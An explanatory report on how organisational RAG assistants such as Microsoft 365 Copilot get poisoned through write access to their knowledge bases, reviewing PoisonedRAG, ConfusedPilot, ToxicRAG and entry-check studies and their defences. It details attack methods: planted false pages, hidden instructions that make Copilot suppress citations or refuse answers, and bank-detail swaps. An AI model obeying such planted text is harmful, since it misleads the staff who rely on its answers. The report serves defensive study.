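# Access controls and output audits for organisational AI assistants that draw on user-contributed or external content

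## How an organisation's assistant takes in content, and how guidance gets poisoned

Many organisations now give their staff or customers an AI assistant that answers questions from the organisation's own documents, such as policies, wiki pages, shared files, support tickets and sometimes email. These assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. The documents an assistant draws on are called its knowledge base.

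RAG appeals to organisations because it saves them from retraining a model whenever a rule changes. When a payroll team edits a page, the assistant's answers change too. Anyone else who can edit that page or add another can also change the answers. Poisoned guidance is a wrong or manipulated answer that results from content someone planted in the assistant's sources. Organisations defend against it with access controls, which limit what enters the knowledge base or what the assistant may use from it, and with output audits, which are planned checks of the answers.

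### From a written page to an answer

Consider an employee who asks a staff assistant how to change the bank account that receives her salary. The payroll team has a page on this in the company's shared document store: staff make the change in the HR portal and confirm it with a code, and payroll accepts no requests by email. (The company is invented, but the steps below are those of commercial systems.)

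When she asks, the assistant searches an index, a searchable version of the documents into which software copied the page some time earlier. According to Microsoft, the index for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, includes users' mailboxes and text files from SharePoint, Microsoft's shared storage service. New documents enter the index daily if they are on a site that two or more people can open, and later edits to an indexed document take effect at once. Indexing starts automatically and administrators cannot switch it off, though they can exclude particular sites. So unless the company has added its own approval step, nobody approves the payroll page after it is saved and before Copilot can retrieve it.

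*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a security study of Copilot, describes the next steps for RAG systems in general. Software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The software can therefore match a question about "the account my salary goes into" to a passage headed "updating payment details", even though they share no words. Copilot also matches keywords and ranks results partly by signals about the user and her close colleagues.

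Software then combines the chosen passages and the question into a longer text, the modified prompt, and sends it to the model. The model writes an answer, which may go through a compliance check before the employee sees it, often with a link to the source.

Suppose a colleague saves a second page with a title much like payroll's, but this one tells readers to email their new account number to an address the colleague controls. It goes into the index like the first page and matches the question just as well, because vector search measures whether a passage is about the question, and both pages are.

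### Permission to read and permission to write

Vendors' assurances about these products mostly concern who can read what. Microsoft states that Copilot surfaces only organisational data that the individual user has at least permission to view. This restriction is important for confidentiality, because without it a junior employee could ask the assistant for the directors' salaries. It does very little about the false payroll page, which the employee is allowed to read because the colleague who wrote it shared it with the whole company. The author of a file on a shared drive usually decides who can open it, so an attacker can pass the reading check by sharing the file widely.

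The attacker needs write access, which is the ability to add or change content that the assistant may retrieve, whether or not anyone granted it for that purpose. For example, an employee might get editing rights on a team site in order to file meeting minutes. Once the company connects an assistant to that site, the employee can use the same rights to influence the assistant's answers to colleagues.

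RoyChowdhury and colleagues built their threat model on this gap. Their attacker is an ordinary employee who stores a file in the company drive and shares it, but has no permissions on the victim's other documents. They call the result a "confused deputy" problem, an old security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into acting on their behalf. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also treats this position as the realistic one, with an attacker who can insert documents but can't read or delete existing ones. Even if an assistant enforced every read permission perfectly, that would not hinder such an attacker.

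NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems for weaknesses before release, separates the two faults in the same way. The first is a failure to reproduce reading permissions, for instance when the account that copies documents into the index can see more than the users can. The second, which NVIDIA also commonly finds, is broad access to write to the store. Each fault can make the other worse. Microsoft warns that when an organisation connects outside systems to Copilot, a change in permissions may take up to 24 hours to reach the assistant, and an item configured as visible to everyone is open to the whole organisation whatever the original system allowed. Both are reading faults, but they also widen the audience for anything planted.

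In computer security, Biba's integrity model of 1977 forbids an entity from reading information of lower integrity than its own, as *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) summarises it. Applied strictly to the payroll case, an assistant that gives guidance on pay could not draw on any page that the general staff can edit. This would exclude the colleague's page but also most of the company wiki, so in practice organisations look for a looser rule. The tools do not provide one. FAISS, a common library for vector search, does not track who owns a document or who may write one, so the surrounding system has to add this, as *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out. Role-based access control can set writing rights as well as reading rights for each type of user, but *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that checking identity before retrieval is no longer sufficient, because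 ordinary permission rules hardly constrain what a model does with a passage once it has it.

### Who can write

Staff are the obvious contributors, adding content through wikis and shared drives. In the threat model of *TriShieldRAG*, anyone who can edit a shared wiki page or upload a document to an open collection has enough access to be an attacker, even without technical knowledge of the assistant.

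Customers also contribute content, because a support assistant that searches past tickets is searching text that customers typed. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists issue reports, the software equivalent of these tickets, among the sources an attacker may write to, along with documentation, logs and messages from other AI agents. RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that companies give assistants their own write permissions so that they can automate work, and a summary that an assistant saves to the shared drive can presumably become a source for a later answer.

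Outsiders can get content to an assistant through email and web pages. NVIDIA's team observes that if an assistant retrieves from a user's inbox, anyone who knows this can put content in front of it by sending the user an email. If the assistant searches the web, anyone who can comment on a page it finds can do the same.

In many deployments, however, the assistant retrieves from a fixed collection whose sources are known in advance and to which few people can write, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). If an assistant answers only from a manufacturer's printed manuals, there is little risk of a colleague poisoning its guidance. Connecting more sources makes the assistant more useful but also increases its exposure.

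### False statements, planted instructions and honest mistakes

Planted content is either a false statement, such as the wrong procedure on the colleague's page, or an instruction to the model, such as to prefer one document or leave out a link. Planted instructions are a form of indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads instructions hidden in content and may follow them as if the user or operator had given them. This works because the passages and the user's question reach the model in the same stretch of text.

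RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed the difference in a fictional company. A saleswoman planted a report that a product's revenue was falling, while her manager's genuine report showed strong growth. When an executive asked about sales, Copilot presented both versions and linked to both reports. The researchers counted this as a failed attack, since the executive would probably become suspicious. When the planted file also carried instructions to the assistant, Copilot used the false report and ignored the others. A further instruction removed the citation. These results date from 2024 and concern one product, and success rates in experiments on such attacks vary widely with the set-up. The false report failed without instructions because Copilot also presented the true one. If payroll has never written a page about bank details, a false statement about them has nothing to contradict it and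 may succeed without instructions.

According to press accounts, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, demonstrated both forms at the Black Hat security conference in the same year, in attacks involving bank details. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, describes an outsider who emails an employee false bank details for a business she pays; Copilot then brings up that email when she asks for the account. In TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*, the email carries hidden instructions that make the chatbot swap one set of bank details for another, even if the victim never opens the message. Microsoft said at the time that it was working with Bargury on fixes.

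An honest mistake can produce the same wrong answer as either. Imagine that payroll did accept changes by email until last year, and that the old page is still in the index. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how much damage such pages do, using 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had reversed. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then gave it one genuine but outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, it overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. An instruction to follow the document raised the figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. (Their title uses "poisoning" for this; in the terms used above it is not poisoned guidance, because nobody planted anything.)

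Showing the models dates changed little. But when the text explicitly said when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. Stating an expiry date in the text of the old payroll page may therefore help more than an accurate "last modified" stamp. The experiment probably understates the problem for internal guidance, because its models already knew the right answer. No model learns a particular company's payroll procedure in training, so it has no knowledge of its own to check the page against.

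*RAGStress* (2026) supports this with a benchmark that simulates outdated values, mistyped figures, leftover old versions and contradictory pages in a collection of 182,546 documents. Faults of this kind overturned between 25% and 72% of answers that had been right on clean data. The documents are synthetic variations on test questions, so the range is a poor guide to error rates in a real wiki. Answers can also be wrong when no document is at fault. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) catalogues errors that arise when the model writes its answer, including invented details and answers where it should have declined.

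The cause of a wrong answer determines which control can help. A scanner for hidden instructions will miss a plain false statement or a genuine policy that is out of date. Someone who already knows the correct procedure and asks the assistant for it will notice all three problems, but cannot tell from the wrong answer alone whether to discipline a colleague or update a page.

### Where an organisation can act

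An organisation can intervene at four points along the payroll page's route.

An organisation can first guard against poisoning when content enters the knowledge base. It can reduce the number of people who can write to the payroll site, and it can add an entry check, in which software or a person inspects a document before the assistant can retrieve it. Both measures depend on provenance, the record of who wrote a document, when, and how it reached the knowledge base.

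Once content has entered the system, an organisation can limit which sources the assistant uses. An allow list names the only sources it may draw on, while a deny list names those it may not. NVIDIA suggests less strict options, such as keeping external email separate from other sources, or letting users choose between their own documents, their organisation's documents and all sources.

Ranking is a less restrictive control. Administrators can mark the payroll team's page as an authoritative source so that the assistant ranks it above others. NVIDIA recommends the similar approach of keeping tightly controlled document sets for particular subjects, such as HR. However, ranking leaves the planted page in the index, so the assistant may still retrieve it when the official page doesn't cover a question.

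The last point is the answer. An output audit either samples real answers or puts prepared questions to the assistant. These questions often come from a question set, a fixed list with known correct answers that auditors reuse in each audit. Traceback means working back from a wrong answer to the document that caused it.

Researchers have studied these points very unevenly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences by where in the pipeline each one mainly acts. Of the attacks, 42 tamper with the stored content. Only four defences work on that content, two by recording where documents come from and two by tracing bad answers to the passages responsible. Most of the rest act later or protect confidentiality. Many of the later ones look for passages that seem abnormal, so they are unlikely to catch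 a fluent false page that resembles every other page on the site. These counts cover only academic publications, and companies may well do more at the point where content enters the system.

### What the controls cost

All of these measures have drawbacks, and five recur. NVIDIA's team concedes that restricting who can write content the assistant reads is difficult because it often damages the feature people wanted. For example, an assistant that cannot read incoming email cannot summarise a day's email.

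- Missing answers are questions that the assistant could have answered correctly from documents it may no longer use. Copilot has an awkward case of this. If an administrator excludes a SharePoint site from the index, the site also vanishes from ordinary search, and Microsoft offers no way to do one without the other. Microsoft suggests the step only for sensitive material such as payroll data. Yet a company that excludes its payroll site to protect salaries may remove the correct bank-details page too, and leave a colleague's version elsewhere as the best match.
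- Stale content is guidance that has changed in reality but not yet in the assistant's answers. Every day that a correction waits for approval, the old page keeps answering.
- Effort for contributors covers forms, templates and waiting, and also the pages people never write because of them. The second part is hard to count, since it leaves no record.
- Reviewers' time is the number of documents multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Forty new pages a day at six minutes each come to four hours, or half of somebody's job.
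- Good documents wrongly rejected are the errors of the entry check. If an automatic scanner stops 5% of good pages, the same company loses two a day, or about 500 in a working year. Should an attacker try only once or twice in that year, almost everything the scanner stops will be legitimate, and staff will learn to wave its warnings through.

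## How little write access an attacker needs: PoisonedRAG and ConfusedPilot

In the payroll example, one colleague saved one false page. Experiments since 2024 suggest that one to five documents per question are often enough for an attack to succeed, however large the knowledge base is, so an attacker may not need to add enough false pages for anybody to notice. The experiments also show conditions in which five documents work poorly, and an organisation can create some of these conditions itself.

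### PoisonedRAG: five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, reports an experiment that many later studies build on. The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, then adds a few short texts to the knowledge base. The attacker cannot read the existing documents or query the assistant and, in the main version, does not know which search model the assistant uses.

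A planted text must meet two conditions. The search must rank it among the few passages that go to the model (the retrieval condition), and the text must lead the model to the false answer (the generation condition). The researchers tested the second condition by giving a model only the planted text and checking whether it produced the false answer.

PoisonedRAG also tested texts that met only one condition. Texts that exactly matched a question but contained no false answer always reached the model, but it gave the false answer for only 3% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Texts written to steer the model, without regard to the search, never reached it, and it gave the false answer for 2% of questions.

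Plain false statements that nobody had tuned to the search worked much better. On Natural Questions, only about half of them reached the model, yet the false answer appeared 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages, it appeared every time. I think this is the most relevant result for an ordinary company, because an employee needs no technical skill to write a false page on the right subject.

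The researchers tested the full attack on three knowledge bases. Two came from Wikipedia, with 2,681,468 passages for Natural Questions and 5,233,329 for HotpotQA. The third held 8,841,823 web passages for MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches. The researchers chose 100 factual questions from each set and planted five texts per question. For each question, the assistant passed the five best-matching passages to the model. Without any attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. The table gives the share of questions for which it gave the attacker's answer with the planted texts in place.

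| Model that wrote the answers | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Vicuna 7B | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Vicuna 33B | 91% | 96% | 89% |

GPT-4 resisted the attack no better than a small Llama model, probably because it rarely had a true passage to rely on. With five planted texts and five retrieved passages per question, about 96% of the passages that reached the model on Natural Questions were planted.

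The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any answer that contained the false one, including a few in which the model went on to explain that the claim was untrue. When the researchers scored the Natural Questions answers by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92% against GPT-4 and from 92% to 87% against GPT-3.5.

### Why the count matters more than the share

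Five texts among 2.68 million is about one in 536,000. Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a Wikipedia chatbot with 21,015,324 passages, where the planted share was almost eight times smaller. The attack succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 97% in the earlier test. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on fact-checking systems that use retrieval. Its success rate averaged 86% when planted passages made up less than one in a million.

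The share matters so little because the model never reads the whole knowledge base. Suppose the assistant passes *k* passages to the model, the attacker plants *N* texts on a question, and *g* genuine passages match the question better than the planted ones do. If the planted texts all match about equally well, and better than everything else, the number that reach the model is

min(*N*, *k* − *g*), or zero if *g* is at least *k*.

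The size of the knowledge base does not appear in this expression. Ten thousand pages about travel expenses add nothing to *g* when the question is about bank details. If there are five places and one genuine payroll page ranks above five planted pages, the model sees one true passage and four false ones.

Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. On Natural Questions, one planted passage produced the false answer 48% of the time, two 76%, three 84%, four 90% and five 100%. On the other two datasets, one planted passage succeeded 54% and 44% of the time. A single planted passage therefore worked about half the time, and on Natural Questions each further one added less than the first.

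An organisation can therefore be vulnerable even if 99.9% of its documents come from trusted people. Because an attacker needs so few documents, spot checks will probably miss them. If a reviewer reads a random 1% of all documents, the chance of finding at least one of five planted ones is about 5%.

The damage is also narrow, which makes it hard to notice. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, planted texts appeared among the retrieved passages for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. Someone who tested the poisoned assistant on unrelated topics, such as holiday allowances or parking, would find nothing wrong.

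### The defences that failed

Zou and colleagues tried four defences that an operator could add cheaply.

- Rewording the user's question before the search, so that planted texts no longer match it so closely, lowered success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.
- Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model, could not separate the two kinds of text without also discarding a large fraction of the genuine ones. A language model had written the planted texts, so they read normally.
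- Removing duplicate texts changed nothing, because no two planted texts were identical.
- Passing 50 passages to the model instead of five left the attack with 41% on HotpotQA, even though only about a tenth of the passages were then planted. It also makes every answer more expensive.

More complex systems were somewhat less vulnerable. Two designs that assess the retrieved passages before using them still gave the false answer 73% to 87% of the time. An agent that searched in several steps gave it 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three question sets.

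Later defences work better but reduce usefulness more. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) re-ran the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions and got a success rate of 62% rather than 97%. They had used a weaker model to write the planted texts, and success rose to 84% when they used GPT-4.1 instead. Five of the seven defences they tried against the 62% version left success at 57% or above. The best, TrustRAG, cut it to 5% by grouping the retrieved passages, discarding suspicious groups and having the model consult its own knowledge.

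However, TrustRAG often threw out every retrieved passage even when all of them were genuine. In most settings its accuracy was more than 20% below that of an ordinary assistant that nobody had attacked. A staff assistant with this problem would leave many questions unanswered.

Defences that look for groups of suspicious passages may also miss an attack when only a few planted documents are retrieved. *GuardRAG* (2026), which removes such groups, lists this among its limitations because the pattern may be too faint. It may also remove genuine documents that closely agree with each other, such as a company's several pages on one policy.

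Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. They found that defences can introduce the attacker's answer where it would not otherwise have appeared, and that the ranking of defences changed with the criterion for success. A lower attack success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence has improved an assistant's answers.

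### ConfusedPilot: ordinary sharing rights in Microsoft 365 Copilot

PoisonedRAG used systems the researchers had built themselves. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested a commercial product, Copilot as it was in August 2024. The saleswoman in their tests could save a file on the shared drive and let colleagues open it, but had no other rights. Her false report worked only once it included instructions.

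The same rights could also let her stop Copilot from answering. In another test, the planted file was labelled confidential, and Copilot then declined to answer any questions about the subject, although the manager's genuine report was still available. An employee could in this way hide a correct document that she had no permission to change. Users would see a refusal on security grounds and probably look no further.

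False information could also spread beyond the planted file. If a colleague saves Copilot's answer in a new document, Copilot may later use that document as a source. The attacker can then delete the planted file. If the planted instructions also suppressed the citation, nothing in the new document leads back to her.

The attacks took effect within minutes. To time them, the researchers filled a SharePoint drive with 100 to 500 genuine documents on the subject and repeatedly asked Copilot the same question. One planted file among 100 genuine ones changed the answer after 74 seconds, and 50 among 500 did so after 406 seconds. Suppressing the citation or forcing a refusal took longer, up to about 12 minutes.

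Planting more files slowed the change, since Copilot had more to index. A single document was again enough, this time against a hundred genuine ones, but only because it contained instructions. These figures measure delays, not the share of attempts that failed.

Copilot kept using the planted file for about 42 seconds after it was deleted, with a citation that led to a missing page, so the reader could not open the file or check who wrote it. When the attacker kept the file and removed only the false passage, the effect lasted about 74 seconds. Copilot kept using genuine documents for longer, roughly 164 seconds after deletion. This is also a confidentiality risk, because a sensitive file that somebody shared by accident and then withdrew could still appear in an answer.

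The window lasts only seconds or minutes, so an attacker would need luck or good timing to use it. In the 2024 version of the paper, the heading of this part includes a note that it needs rewriting. I would worry more about the answers that people copy into documents during that window.

The researchers propose several mitigations, none of which they tested:

- Checking retrieved documents and prompts for planted instructions, for example with Microsoft's Prompt Shield. They expect it to miss some attacks and to block some legitimate questions.
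- Separating the user's instructions from the retrieved text, so that the model obeys only the user. The difficulty is that some documents contain instructions the user wants followed, such as a guide to writing sales reports.
- Information flow control inside the model, which would track which data influenced an answer and block answers that break a rule. They knew of no working implementation.
- Updating the index whenever a document changes. This would close the window after deletion, but answers would take longer and need more computing power.

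The timings are the part most likely to be out of date. If Copilot now indexes documents as Microsoft's current documentation describes, there is no longer a lag after an edit, and a newly planted file may take up to a day to have an effect, rather than minutes. A later section covers Microsoft's documented controls over which sources Copilot uses.

A description of the index can't show whether planted instructions still override genuine documents after the fixes Microsoft was working on in 2024. The 2024 results establish that an ordinary employee could use planted instructions to override genuine documents in a product already on sale, but they should not be quoted as success rates for today's Copilot.

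### One document: ToxicRAG

An attacker with five texts can crowd accurate ones out of the search results, but a single text has to outweigh whatever else the search returns. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) explains that this is hard because models prefer a claim on which several documents agree and lean towards what they already know. It describes a one-document attack that beat earlier methods by 22% to 47% across six models. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question.

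The most recent attempt, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a planted document written like news that the accepted answer has changed. The document states the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to official-sounding bodies. This is a clever way to target organisations, where guidance does change and staff expect to read that a procedure has been replaced.

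Lu and colleagues planted one document for each of 100 questions from the same three sets that Zou and colleagues used. Two small Llama models and two small Qwen models wrote the answers. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of the Natural Questions items, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA and 61% to 63% of MS MARCO. Also limited to one document, the PoisonedRAG method succeeded 22% to 46% of the time, which fits the earlier finding that a single planted passage among five succeeds about half the time.

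These numbers need heavy discounting because the main test indexed only a small fraction of the original collections, which hold millions of passages: 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. All 100 planted documents went into the same index, so they made up nearly half of the one for Natural Questions. On average, 47% of the passages that reached the model on Natural Questions were planted, many of them presumably about other questions.

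The MS MARCO result is the most informative because that dataset had the most genuine passages. Planted documents reached the model for only 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of all questions. So planted documents nearly always changed the answer when they reached the model.

In a separate run, Lu and colleagues raised the number of genuine HotpotQA documents from 1,000 to 100,000, and their attack's success varied less than a rival attack's. That agrees with the argument that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the collection. But the extra documents were drawn at random, so most would not have been about the question and could not compete with the poisoned ones for retrieval.

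Each figure also comes from a single run, and results vary between runs. For the same stated set-up on Natural Questions, with the same Llama and search models, one table gives 88% and another 71%. The gap is 10 points on HotpotQA and 6 on MS MARCO. ToxicRAG led the best rival attack by between 0 and 11 points, so I would not put any weight on the ranking. The paper acknowledges that different runs may have used different questions, and it tests no defences. The results still show that one well-written document can be enough against small models, which Zou and colleagues' figures had already suggested.

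### How far this carries to real organisations

All of these attackers know the question in advance. In practice, attackers have to guess its subject but not its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues reworded each question five ways, the attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time, but the test on 1,000 other questions showed that the subject has to be right. Outsiders may struggle to guess it, whereas an employee knows that colleagues ask how to change their bank details, reset a password or claim expenses. Planted instructions require even less guessing, since those in the ConfusedPilot tests applied to any question on the subject.

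The attacks became less effective when Zhang and colleagues simulated chats of several turns, in which the assistant rewrites the user's latest question in light of the earlier ones before it searches. The planted texts no longer matched the rewritten question so well. According to *Confundo* (2026), earlier attacks work only when the system does not cut documents into passages, for example because they are short. This limit is weak, because attackers decide how long their own pages are.

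Competition from genuine documents is the strongest limit anyone has measured. Zhang and colleagues had a model write extra passages supporting the correct answers to 100 target questions in each of five sets. They added either five or 30 of these passages per question, then ran the PoisonedRAG attack again.

| Question set | Original knowledge base | Five more genuine passages per question | Thirty more |
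|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% |

Five malicious passages for each of 100 questions make 500 passages, or less than 0.02% of the Natural Questions knowledge base. In the original collection, the search usually found only one passage with the correct answer, which left four of the five retrieved places for the attacker. So for defenders as well as attackers, the number of malicious passages matters more than their share of the knowledge base.

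A company would probably get less protection than this, because the researchers began every added passage with the target question so that the search would rank it highly. Few wikis contain 30 pages like that for each question, though a page of frequently asked questions comes close to being one. Stronger attacks also held up better. A version of the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* still succeeded on 50% of the Natural Questions items after five additions and 20% after thirty. On MS MARCO, it succeeded on 66% and 44%.

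The success rate also leaves out some of the harm. With five added passages, the assistant gave the attacker's answer for only 11% of the Natural Questions items, but it answered only 65% correctly, compared with 98% without an attack. In the remaining cases it gave neither answer. An employee who gets a muddled reply about her bank details is safer than one who gets the attacker's address, but she still doesn't have the correct information.

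An organisation could copy the method by writing several pages on each of the few questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm. I think this is a good idea for perhaps a dozen subjects but not for the whole wiki, because somebody has to update every copy when the rule changes.

Using a newer model is a less dependable defence. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models in 2025 and found all of them substantially vulnerable, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most resistant. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested five models on only 15 attack scenarios, and the number of successful attacks ranged from seven (47%) for GPT-5.3 to 14 (93%) for Llama 4. GPT-5.3 resisted just one more scenario than the much older GPT-4o.

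In the same tests, the rate at which models broke safety rules improved more clearly, falling from 87% for GPT-4o to 33% for GPT-5.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them only 7% of the time, yet the attacks succeeded against it in 60% of scenarios. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse dangerous content, so the model may still repeat a wrong address for payroll, which does not look dangerous.

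*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors and found that success rates depended strongly on the model, as did which attack worked best. A company that tests its assistant against one published attack has therefore learned little about the others, and may have to test again whenever its vendor changes the model.

Better reasoning in the model may even help an attacker. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that spreads a false claim over several documents, so that the model reaches the false conclusion by combining them. The attack worked more than 80% of the time across three models, and the models with stronger reasoning were more vulnerable. An entry check that reads one document at a time would probably pass each of them.

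In one respect, an attacker has an easier task in a workplace than in these experiments. The test questions are mostly about public facts, which models often know from training, but no model learns one company's payroll rules that way. Of the two obstacles in *One Shot Dominance*, the model's own knowledge and agreement among documents, only the second remains, and it is slight where a company has written a single page on a subject, or none.

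## Screening documents on entry: a runbook assistant with a poisoned runbook

An organisation can try to keep planted documents from reaching its assistant by checking documents on entry. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested such a check on an assistant that helps engineers find out why a server application has failed. The check stopped a poisoned document every time, but the assistant did not follow the document even when the check was off.

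The document was a runbook, a written procedure for dealing with a known fault. Many people can usually edit an organisation's runbooks, which may sit on a wiki, in a shared code repository, or in a collection that software fills automatically from support tickets. An attacker who changes one needs no access to the machine that runs the model.

### The experiment

The assistant works with Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines (a cluster). When an application fails, the assistant collects log lines and status records, picks the 25 most relevant, and passes them to the model with the runbooks. The model returns a probable cause, the evidence for it, a step from a runbook and a confidence level. It cannot run commands, so a poisoned runbook could cause damage only if an engineer followed the advice. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has 14 billion parameters and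 ran on one workstation with no outside connection.

Patel and colleagues caused the faults themselves, so they knew the right answer each time. They gave an application too little memory, pointed an update to a software version that did not exist, switched off a service that another application needed, and blocked outgoing network traffic. They caused each fault five times and had the assistant analyse every occurrence in five configurations, for a total of 100 analyses.

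Three configurations differed in how widely the assistant searched for evidence: one component, the application's own section of the cluster (its namespace), or the whole cluster. The remaining two also searched the namespace, but one skipped the step that merges repeated log lines and the other skipped the entry check.

The poisoned runbook contained an instruction to delete the namespace, and with it the application. The entry check compared each runbook with a short list of text patterns typical of planted instructions and kept out any file that matched. It rejected the poisoned runbook in all 80 analyses run with the check on. In the 20 analyses run with the check off, the runbook always reached the model, but the model never recommended the deletion. The model identified the right cause in 17 of those 20, compared with 18 of 20 in the same configuration with the check on.

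### What 80 rejections and 20 refusals are worth

Fixed rules give the same verdict on the same file every time, so the 80 rejections count as only one observation and don't show how the check would handle a different runbook. Patel and colleagues expect that subtler wording that presented the deletion as standard practice would get past their rules.

They also acknowledge that the check prevented nothing, because the model resisted without it. They attribute this resistance to the model's concrete evidence of another cause, such as a record that the system had shut an application down for using too much memory. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the model weak evidence or none. They tried one crudely worded instruction on one model, and call the behaviour of smaller models the most important open question about the check.

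Twenty analyses are also too few to rule out occasional obedience. Zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, by the type of confidence interval that Patel and colleagues use for accuracy. The uncertainty is larger than that because the 20 analyses cover only four faults, repeated five times each.

An engineer who reads the advice might catch a bad recommendation, but the assistant's citations would not always help. In all 25 analyses of the blocked network, the assistant cited evidence of a symptom rather than the cause, even when it had named the cause correctly.

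Patel and colleagues do not report how many genuine runbooks the check would reject. Wrongful rejection is a bigger concern for runbooks than for most documents because runbooks consist of instructions, and some genuine ones tell engineers to delete things. A useful check has to distinguish instructions meant for the engineer from instructions meant for the model.

### Pattern rules: TriShieldRAG

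All three researchers also worked on *TriShieldRAG*, which has a more elaborate entry check. It gives each document three scores between 0 and 1:

- *r*, for repetitive wording.
- *a*, for suspicious patterns. A document gets 0.5 if it contains the target question word for word, 0.4 if it is short and contains a question-like sentence, and 0.3 if it uses stock phrases that claim authority. The total cannot exceed 1.
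- *o*, for how far the document's vector lies from the average of the knowledge base.

The check then computes

max(*r*, *a*, 0.7*o* + 0.3 max(*r*, *a*))

and blocks the document if the result is at least 0.5.

Against the published PoisonedRAG texts, the full system cut the attack's success from 79% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 10% on HotpotQA. Nearly all of this improvement came from the entry check. But each of those texts contained the target question word for word, so they all scored exactly 0.5, just enough to meet the threshold. The other two patterns never applied, and *o* was always zero because the software never calculated the average that *o* depends on.

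When the researchers removed the repeated question and gave the texts ordinary titles, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.31. The check then blocked none of the 500 texts on any of the three question sets. Without any defence, the change lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, but only from 89% to 86% on HotpotQA.

*TriShieldRAG* has two further layers, which rank the retrieved passages by trust and ask three models from different companies the question. Once the planted texts had passed the entry check, these layers did not help. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions with the full system and 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA the figures were 85% and 86%.

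The trust ranking placed passages higher when they shared words with the others retrieved, and texts written to support one false claim share many words. When the models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted passages, which could include the genuine one. The vote also failed as a safeguard. When all five passages were planted, the models' average agreement was 0.96 and they gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time.

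In an ordinary company, the rule about repeated questions could also block a page of frequently asked questions, because it contains employees' questions almost word for word. *TriShieldRAG* does not report a false rejection rate for its entry check, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

Other defences depend on the same quirk in the test data. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. At least eight used planted texts that contained the target question, and five more used texts that stood out by their length or repetition. When Kumar and Sahaym removed only the question from the PoisonedRAG texts, the search still retrieved 93% of them, but a published filter called RAGuard went from missing 19% to missing 76%.

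### Hidden text and trained classifiers

Some planted text is invisible to human readers, but software still copies it into the index. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) lists a 74.4% success rate for one attack that uses hidden text. An entry check can compare the text the software extracts with the text a person would see on the page and show a reviewer the difference, without having to interpret the text. Genuine files also contain hidden material, such as comments, image descriptions and hidden spreadsheet columns, so it makes more sense to strip the hidden text or flag the file than to reject it. The check does not detect false statements in visible text.

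A classifier is a model trained on examples to distinguish planted text from ordinary text, so it can recognise wordings that nobody put on a list. But *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that general detectors of planted instructions became much less effective when attackers reworded the instructions or left them out. These detectors judge each document on its own and often need it to contain an explicit instruction.

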